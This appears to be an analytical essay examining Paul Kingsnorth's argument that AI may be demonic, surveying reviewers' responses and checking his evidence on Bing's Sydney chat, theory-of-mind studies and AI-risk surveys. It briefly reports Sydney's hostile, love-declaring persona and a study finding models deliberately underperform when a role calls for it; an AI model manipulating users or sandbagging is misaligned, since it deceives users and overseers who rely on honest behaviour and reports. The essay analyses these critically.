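One commenter at The Free Press could not believe that Kingsnorth's article was the strongest case against Andreessen, and felt it "validated Marc's claim too easily". The reader had a point about the pairing, because an editor who wants to show that worry about AI is rational should not choose a writer who begins by declining to prove anything. The charge is weaker as a criticism of Kingsnorth himself, because Andreessen meant to embarrass researchers by comparing their beliefs to a religion, and Kingsnorth says openly that his belief is religious. Andreessen's better question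 is what would prove the fear wrong, and Kingsnorth does not answer it in the essay.

Other commenters disagreed about how much the supernatural part mattered. One wrote that Kingsnorth "goes off into the ether" but is right that AI is developing faster than societies can manage. Another was frustrated that he never discusses what consciousness is, or how a conscious machine would differ from one that imitated consciousness. A third defended him in Aristotle's terms. This reader argued that modern scientists ask what things are made of and what set them in motion but no longer ask what they are for, so people like Andreessen have no way to talk about meaning.

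The most radical reply came from a reader who accepted much of Kingsnorth's picture of computers as a body and agreed that a new life was being born, but thought people should let it happen. The reader compared humans to the cells of an embryo. A cell might object that the growing body would soon matter more than any one cell, but nobody would think that a reason to stop the growth. To answer this reader, Kingsnorth needs a further argument that the thing being born is evil.

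A commenter on the original Substack post, by contrast, was willing to call evil anything that drives people away from love, goodness, truth and beauty, but added, "There's no need for magic or spirits to make that argument." These few comments came from people who chose to write in, so they don't show what most readers thought.

### Christian reviewers of the book

Several Christians who reviewed *Against the Machine* accepted that AI might be demonic. Tyson is suspicious because nobody can see how language models work, and he describes them as a black box that replicates human reasoning. He agrees with the Oxford mathematician John Lennox, author of *2084*, that demonic intelligences might reach into the human world through such a thing, and reports that Lennox identifies it with the Beast of Revelation.

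Tyson also rejects the common view that minds arise from complex matter. He does not connect the two points, but together they could support an argument that if a computer appears to have a mind, that mind must have come from somewhere other than matter. The argument works only if the computer really has a mind, and Tyson himself says that these models mimic reasoning.

The Russell Moore Show, a Christianity Today podcast, advertised its interview with Kingsnorth in similar terms. The episode description presents AI "not as invention, but as invocation". It says this sounds insane until one learns that the people creating these systems don't fully understand them. This is the same argument from ignorance that Tyson makes.

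The reviewer for Crisis Magazine, a Catholic publication, called "The Universal" one of the most illuminating chapters in the book and wrote that it "only confirms my suspicions that AI is demonic", but disliked much of the rest. The reviewer argued that a Christian should not think that technology drives history, because God is always at work in human affairs. The review also says that people can use technology in the right way and for the right end, and that a man who earns his living by writing on a computer must see some good in computers. These views are hard to reconcile, because if AI is demonic, it isn't clear what using it rightly would mean. The reviewer never says whether AI is an exception to the claim that technology can be used well.

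Hoyt, in *Is AI the Anti-Christ?*, a 2026 piece for the New Oxford Review, reverses Kingsnorth's central image. Where Kingsnorth fears that a spirit is acquiring a body, Hoyt fears that people are losing touch with theirs. In Christian doctrine Christ is the Word made flesh, so Hoyt takes "Antichrist" to mean the enforced separation of word from flesh. Real words, he argues, depend on a body, a time and a place, whereas computers handle language as information that anyone can reproduce anywhere. He calls the Machine "disincarnational logic, realized", and faults Kingsnorth for leaving the incarnate Christ out of the book. Hoyt's version is easier to discuss with unbelievers, because they can ask whether it describes AI fairly without first deciding whether demons exist.

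### Reviewers who doubted the argument

Charles Carman, writing in The New Atlantis, compares Kingsnorth to Mrs Pengelley, an Agatha Christie character who tells the detective Hercule Poirot that she fears someone is slowly poisoning her. Poirot puts off his visit until the next day and finds her dead. Carman thinks Kingsnorth's warning may deserve a quicker response than Poirot's, but he can't find the argument in it. Kingsnorth's signs of the Machine include capitalism, cities, the serpent in Eden and a human desire for control, and Carman judges some of the claims "too vague to call either correct or incorrect". He advises people to read the essays as episodes in a story, whose images stay in the mind longer than its ideas.

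Carman also complains that Kingsnorth passes over his disagreements with the writers he uses. The psychiatrist Iain McGilchrist, for example, criticises the West for relying too heavily on analytical thinking but insists that civilisation could not do without it. "The Universal" treats McLuhan and Kelly in much the same way. Carman nevertheless refuses to dismiss Kingsnorth, because someone who waits to be certain that they are being slowly poisoned will wait too long. This is a good argument for taking precautions, but it doesn't identify the source of the danger, and precautions against the wrong source would not make anyone safer.

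*Opposing the machine*, published in The Ecological Citizen, shares much of Kingsnorth's case against modernity but insists that it doesn't help to think of AI as the Antichrist or Moloch, a god associated with child sacrifice. It argues that materialists and supernaturalists make the same mistake: both split the world into dead matter and disembodied spirit, then defend one half. Kingsnorth's essay is open to this objection because it offers readers a choice between modern materialism and an unseen realm. The critic would rather readers found spirit in living nature, which is close to what Kingsnorth valued as an environmentalist.

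Pinchbeck (2025), in *An Apostate Against the Machine-God*, admires the book and compares Kingsnorth with Nick Land, a philosopher who wants to speed up technological capitalism. Pinchbeck reads both men as believing that an entity sometimes called Ahriman or Moloch is using people to make itself a body and may then discard them, a prospect Land welcomes. Pinchbeck also thinks Kingsnorth is so angry with the left that he has missed the new right-wing politics of technology around Elon Musk and Peter Thiel.

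### Secular explanations of the demon

Kingsnorth is one of many people who describe AI in occult terms. *AI and the devil* (Coyne, 2025) cites a blogger, James Hirsen, who calls AI a "digital Ouija board". Shutt lists Ezra Klein among those who played down the Sydney conversation, but Klein has himself described programmers as casting spells without knowing what will "stumble through the portal".

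The political scientist Henry Farrell quotes that remark in his newsletter, Programmable Mutter, and explains it as a reaction to social and technical systems that people have built but find too complicated to understand. He says their first instinct is to fill these systems with gods and demons, whose wishes would at least make sense. Farrell thinks the forces in these systems are not conscious and cannot want anything. He points out that nobody fully understands markets or bureaucracies either, yet people still manage to live with them and restrain them. This is a strong reply to Tyson and to Moore's podcast, since very few people conclude that a spirit has entered a market because they don't understand how it works.

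In *A Demon in a Box?*, Shira Chess, who teaches media studies at the University of Georgia, traces the AI industry's supernatural language to a 1977 conference where pioneers of AI began their history of the field with the god Hephaestus and the golem. Musk later compared making AI to summoning a demon, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom to creating a genie. Chess reports the suspicion that talk of a coming superintelligence raises the value of the companies that promise it. If so, the talk of gods that Kingsnorth quotes from transhumanists may be partly salesmanship.

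Chess also describes a wine cabinet that a man sold on eBay in 2003 as the home of a malicious spirit. He confessed in 2021 that he had made the story up, yet some owners went on believing in the curse. But explaining why people believe in a demon does not show that there isn't one. Chess answers "Honestly, I don't know" when asked whether there is a demon in AI.

### How much people scoffed

Kingsnorth (2023) wrote "Scoff if you like" in *Rage Against the Machine*, the Free Press version of the essay. Few people seem to have scoffed in print. The Free Press commenters were mostly polite. One would not call Kingsnorth "a rigorous thinker" but doubted that he would claim to be one, and praised the mystical side of his work. A writer on the conservative blog Hot Air found the article depressing and was reminded of C.S. Lewis's *The Screwtape Letters*, in which a senior devil hopes to produce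 a "Materialist Magician".

Reviewers treated the book respectfully too. *What People Say*, on Paul Kingsnorth's website, quotes praise from The Atlantic and the Times Literary Supplement, and a friendly line from The Spectator calling him a mix of Frodo Baggins and the Unabomber, Ted Kaczynski. An author's own selection will leave out insults, but the hostile remarks elsewhere are mild. Belshaw, in *What is still human in our lives lingers on in the interstices*, says only that he doesn't have much time for Kingsnorth. Wayfare's review is serious, despite the joke in its title about the Antichrist and the smart fridge.

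Other people who make similar claims have been mocked more clearly. RealClearReligion's *Is AI Demonic?* (2025) teased the conservative writer Rod Dreher over a chatbot that said it was a demon, but a nice one, adding "(phew)". Christians who find the idea plausible seem to expect this treatment. In Mere Orthodoxy's *Augustine, AI, and the Demon Heuristic*, the writer worries about keeping company with "the most paranoid of the terminally online".

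Aaron Labaree came closest to scoffing at Kingsnorth himself. In *What Moloch Wants*, published in the Cleveland Review of Books, he writes that most reviewers had politely ignored the religion in the book, which makes little sense without it. He thinks the book "could have been a good novel", with the devil as a far better villain than the people who run technology companies. He also accuses Kingsnorth of mistaking what he personally dislikes about modern life, including a tourist village he visited on holiday, for the work of Satan.

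Labaree's serious objection is that nobody is in charge. He describes a subway carriage where every passenger is staring at a phone, and says he wishes he could see a dark rite there. Instead he sees convenience, greed and short-sightedness, which frighten him more than Satan would. "We're not summoning anything," he writes of himself and the other passengers. He argues for this explanation only briefly, but it relies on motives that everyone already knows people have.

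## What Sydney and the essay's other evidence show

### Where Sydney's longings came from

A language model can write lines like Sydney's without any being behind them. It uses the text so far to give each possible next word a probability, picks a word, adds it to the text and starts again. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023) gives a small example of how much the next word depends on the earlier text. Kosinski, a researcher at Stanford, had OpenAI's GPT-4 finish a sentence in which a woman called Sam phones a friend to say she has found a bag full of something. With almost no text before that sentence, GPT-4 completed it with money about 80 percent of the time and with gold another 13 percent. When Kosinski added one line about a bag of popcorn, the answer was popcorn almost 99 percent of the time.

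Roose's questions about an unfiltered shadow self worked on Sydney in much the same way. People have written many stories in which an artificial mind resents its makers and wants to be free, and a model trained on human writing has learned from those stories too. After Roose's questions, a speech about wanting to be free and alive was a likely continuation.

The length of the chat made it harder for the chatbot to leave the role. Kosinski reset the model after every answer so that nothing it had written could affect the next one. Roose's chat ran for two hours, and each reply became part of the text that the model was continuing, so once the chatbot had declared its love, the model was continuing a text with a character in love. This fits Microsoft's explanation that very long chats can confuse the model. Ezra Klein's explanation, as Mere Orthodoxy summarises it, is that Roose wanted to see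 the AI get weird, and it did what it had learned from people's worst fears about AI.

Other parts of the conversation fit this account. The chatbot described nonexistent colleagues as fluently as its longings, and it went back to being a search assistant when Roose asked about rakes. The declaration of love fits less well. Roose had asked for a secret, but not that one, and no one could have predicted it. The account explains what kind of thing a model will write after such questions, but leaves the particular words to chance.

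Harris and Raskin did not think there was a being in the machine either. They told their audience that the chatbot was not "agentically doing all this stuff" to Roose. Kingsnorth adopted their name "Golem" but left out the caveat they gave when they introduced it, that they were not saying these systems "have their own mind and have their own goals".

### What experiments with roles can settle

Researchers have tested how far a model's apparent abilities depend on the character it is playing. *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities* (2024) reports that a model will perform below its real ability when its character requires it.

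Instructions can also improve performance. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models play a 150-round "inspection game". In each round the model, as an employee, chose whether to work or shirk, while a computer opponent, as the employer, chose whether to inspect. To score well, a player had to guess what the employer expected. With ordinary instructions, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 18.5 points a round, well below the 67 people who played the same game. When the researchers told the same model to predict the employer's move before choosing its own, its average rose to 27.8, about level with the human players.

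One transcript is therefore poor evidence of what a model is like when it isn't playing that part. These experiments don't show whether a model has inner experience. An actor who cries out on stage that he is dying is still conscious, even though he isn't dying. Sydney's lines aren't evidence either way, because a model that had learned from human stories could write them whether or not it felt anything.

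### The seven-year-old in the machine

Kingsnorth writes that ChatGPT had the theory of mind of a seven-year-old by November 2022. Harris and Raskin had given that age for January 2022 and "almost" nine for November. Both ages come from the first version of Kosinski's paper, which appeared in February 2023 and reported that the November model solved 93 percent of his tasks.

The tasks are stories about false beliefs, of a kind that psychologists give to children. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and does not look inside. To pass, the model has to predict that Sam will tell her friend about chocolate, even though the story has mentioned the popcorn. The psychologist Tomer Ullman showed that small changes to the stories could make models fail. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes an example in which he made the bag transparent, so that Sam could see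 the popcorn. Models of the time often still answered as though she believed the label.

Kosinski then made the test much harder. He added versions in which Sam looks inside, the label is correct, or a cousin tells her the truth, and he swapped the popcorn and the chocolate in each. A model now had to answer 16 questions correctly to solve one task. The November 2022 model's score fell to 35 percent in one revision and 20 percent in the last. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75 percent of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do. *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), the final journal version, also gives the scores as 20 and 75 percent.

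The new scoring was strict, because a model had to get all 16 answers right to solve a task. A model that chose each answer by coin toss would solve one task in 65,536. A model with a 90 percent chance of getting each answer right, independently of the others, would solve 0.9¹⁶ of the tasks, or about 19 percent. So the November model may well have answered most questions correctly, but it was too unreliable to justify comparing it with a seven-year-old child.

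Kingsnorth also predicted that these systems might surpass people by the following year. That was too early, but by late 2025 it had come true in at least one test. Sohail and colleagues had GPT-5 and 184 people play a version of rock-paper-scissors against opponents that reasoned at three depths. GPT-5 adjusted its reasoning to each opponent and outperformed the people.

None of this shows that the models are conscious, though Kingsnorth says theory of mind indicates consciousness. Kosinski, whose results he was relying on, told the Stanford Graduate School of Business, "I don't claim that it's conscious." Researchers still dispute whether the models represent other minds at all. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) say researchers should first rule out simpler explanations, such as learned associations, as they do with animals. Sohail and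 colleagues also warn that a person and a model can make the same choices by different processes.

Two of Kingsnorth's smaller claims are wrong. He writes that Sydney had enough theory of mind "to convince a reporter he was unhappy with his wife", but the reporter, Roose, told the chatbot the opposite. Kingsnorth also writes that the developers discovered the new ability by accident, but the discovery he had heard about was Kosinski's, and Kosinski had been looking for it. Kosinski had tested earlier models without success and tried again in January 2023 with the latest releases.

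### The AI that learned Persian

The essay's most uncanny detail is the AI that worked in English and "secretly" taught itself Persian. In the talk, Raskin gave a less mysterious account. The developers had trained the model on internet text in many languages, then trained it to answer questions only in English. Once they made the model large enough, it could answer questions in Persian too. It had therefore already read Persian, and the surprise was that a skill learned in one language had carried over to another.

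The secrecy comes from a later part of the talk, where Harris said that such models had "silently taught themselves research-grade chemistry". He meant that nobody had noticed the ability until after the release. Kingsnorth seems to have combined the two examples and changed "silently" to "secretly", which implies deliberate concealment.

Raskin said no one knew why the ability appeared at that size, and Kosinski lists translation among several skills that surprised the models' developers. But the developers' failure to predict the results of their own training falls far short of showing that someone else was responsible for them.

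### Half of AI developers

Kingsnorth's claim that over half of those developing AI saw at least a ten percent chance of human extinction goes back to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, contacted about 4,271 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before. It received 738 replies, some partial, for a response rate of 17 percent. Respondents were selected for their published research and did not have to be building AI products.

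AI Impacts worded the question differently for different random groups. One group estimated the chance that humans would fail to control advanced AI, and that this would cause extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Only 162 people answered this version, and their median was 10 percent, so about half gave that figure or more. Harris left out disempowerment when he quoted the result, and Kingsnorth then left out the failure of control as well. A second group, of 149, estimated the chance of the same outcome from AI advances of any kind, and their median was 5 percent. But a disaster cannot be more likely from one particular cause than from any cause. AI Impacts suggests that the groups differed by chance, or that the more specific story seemed more probable because it was easier to picture. On a broader question about "extremely bad" long-run outcomes, 48 percent gave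 at least a 10 percent chance and 25 percent gave zero.

The next survey was much larger, and its results were similar. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the answers of 2,778 researchers in October 2023. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 percent of them gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The median answer to the question about AI advances of any kind was again 5 percent. The mean was 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), because a minority gave very high numbers. The results also depend heavily on who answers. The same paper reports a median of around 50 percent among the audience at a Harvard event on the subject, before the event began.

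Critics suspected that worried researchers were more likely to reply to the big surveys too. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's organiser answers that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that the median answer among people who had hardly thought about the subject was also 5 percent. This is a good reply about bias, but it doesn't answer the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich's objection, in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that most people who answer such questions are not carrying out a careful risk analysis. The organiser also calls the forecasts rough estimates. In another large survey, only 3 percent of researchers named existential risk as their biggest worry about AI.

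By 2026 some people inside the companies were giving higher figures than Kingsnorth had. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several. Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 percent within three years if nobody regulated AI or slowed it down. These individuals chose to speak, so we can't assume their colleagues agree, but Kingsnorth was right that some of the people building AI are frightened.

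The researchers fear what a capable machine could do, though, rather than a spirit inside it. The 2022 questionnaire included an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wrote that the main concern is "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". A machine that is very good at pursuing the wrong goal could do terrible harm without being conscious. Of the researchers who considered this argument, 82 percent thought the problem was at least moderately important.

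### What the makers' religious talk is evidence of

When Sayers asked in 2025 whether the talk of gods was just Silicon Valley excitement, Kingsnorth replied that since "all these people talk in spiritual terms", others should see the matter in spiritual terms too. But the people he quotes are mostly transhumanists and futurists, whose work involves making large claims about the future. The researchers in the 2023 survey were a more ordinary group, and only about one in ten said they had taken a particular interest in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines.

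Even if every developer spoke like Kurzweil, their words would be evidence of how they see AI, not of what AI is. Robert Oppenheimer named the first atomic bomb test Trinity, and the name is a clue to how he saw the work but not to the properties of plutonium.

The makers' talk of building a god does provide direct evidence for Kingsnorth's other argument, about idolatry. A statue becomes an idol because of how people treat it, whatever it is made of. Engineers who set out to build a god may well design something that invites trust and obedience, and users may give it both. This argument doesn't require anything to inhabit the machine.

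### Whether anything could count against the claim

As Shutt argues, a spirit might be using the program even if engineers could account for every word Sydney wrote. Physics can explain every mark on a love letter by ink and the movement of a hand, and the letter still has an author. But without the author, the marks would not be there.

Sydney's words depended on the numbers that training had fixed in the model, the text of the conversation, and a random draw among likely words. If a spirit changed what Sydney said, it must have interfered with one of these, and the physical account would be incomplete at that point. Kingsnorth doesn't claim that anyone has found such a gap. If the spirit changed nothing, no transcript could reveal it. Shutt's account avoids this dilemma because its spirits act earlier, through the pride of the people who build the machines. That account is consistent, but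 examining the machine will never confirm it.

The claim also has room for almost any result. Sydney's hostility counts as a sign of something dark. A courteous Sydney would not have counted against it, because Christians expect the devil to be charming when it suits him. There is a rule of probability against having it both ways. If H is the claim that a spirit is at work and E is the hostile conversation, then

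P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E).

Someone's confidence in a claim before seeing a result is the average of the confidence they would have after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. If the hostile conversation raises their confidence, a courteous one must lower it, though perhaps only a little. If they would have believed just as firmly after a pleasant chat about the Northern Lights, they have learned nothing about spirits from the hostile conversation.

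A believer can reply that Kingsnorth is making a different kind of judgement. He calls his view an intuition, and Christians weigh such intuitions through discernment, which means judging what spirit is behind something through prayer, experience and the advice of wiser people. This is closer to deciding whether to trust a stranger than to testing a drug. People constantly make such judgements without a controlled experiment, and they are often right to do so.

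However, discernment has its own standards. The First Letter of John tells Christians to test the spirits, and in Matthew's Gospel Jesus says they will know false prophets by their fruits. A test by fruits must be one that AI could pass, so someone who counts deceived or addicted users against AI should also count cured patients in its favour. Discernment also needs accurate facts. A reader who senses something sinister in an AI that secretly learned Persian, or in a chatbot that talked a man out of loving his wife, is responding to things that did not happen.

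### Kingsnorth's five-year test

In September 2025 Kingsnorth himself proposed something like a test, telling Sayers to see what happened over the next five years. Either AI would turn out to be a bubble and burst, and "we've all made a fuss about nothing", or the world would be moving into "very uncharted territory".

A little over a year later there were signs of both. Shares tied to AI fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. AI kept improving over the same months, and in October OpenAI published a collection of mathematical results that its systems had helped to produce. The title *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* reflects how some people took the news. Both can happen at once because share prices depend on what investors expect to earn, and a technology can change the world while earning them less than they expected. Internet shares collapsed in 2000, but the internet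 kept growing, to the point that Kingsnorth could describe it as a nervous system.

A lasting crash in AI would embarrass the people who promised a god, but it would not show that there was no spirit. Since Kingsnorth sees AI as only the latest form of something bigger, he could conclude that the spirit would find another form. Steiner allowed a millennium for Ahriman to arrive. If AI does transform the world, that won't confirm that the spirit exists either, because people who believe in no such spirit expected the same thing, and Kurzweil had given a date for it.
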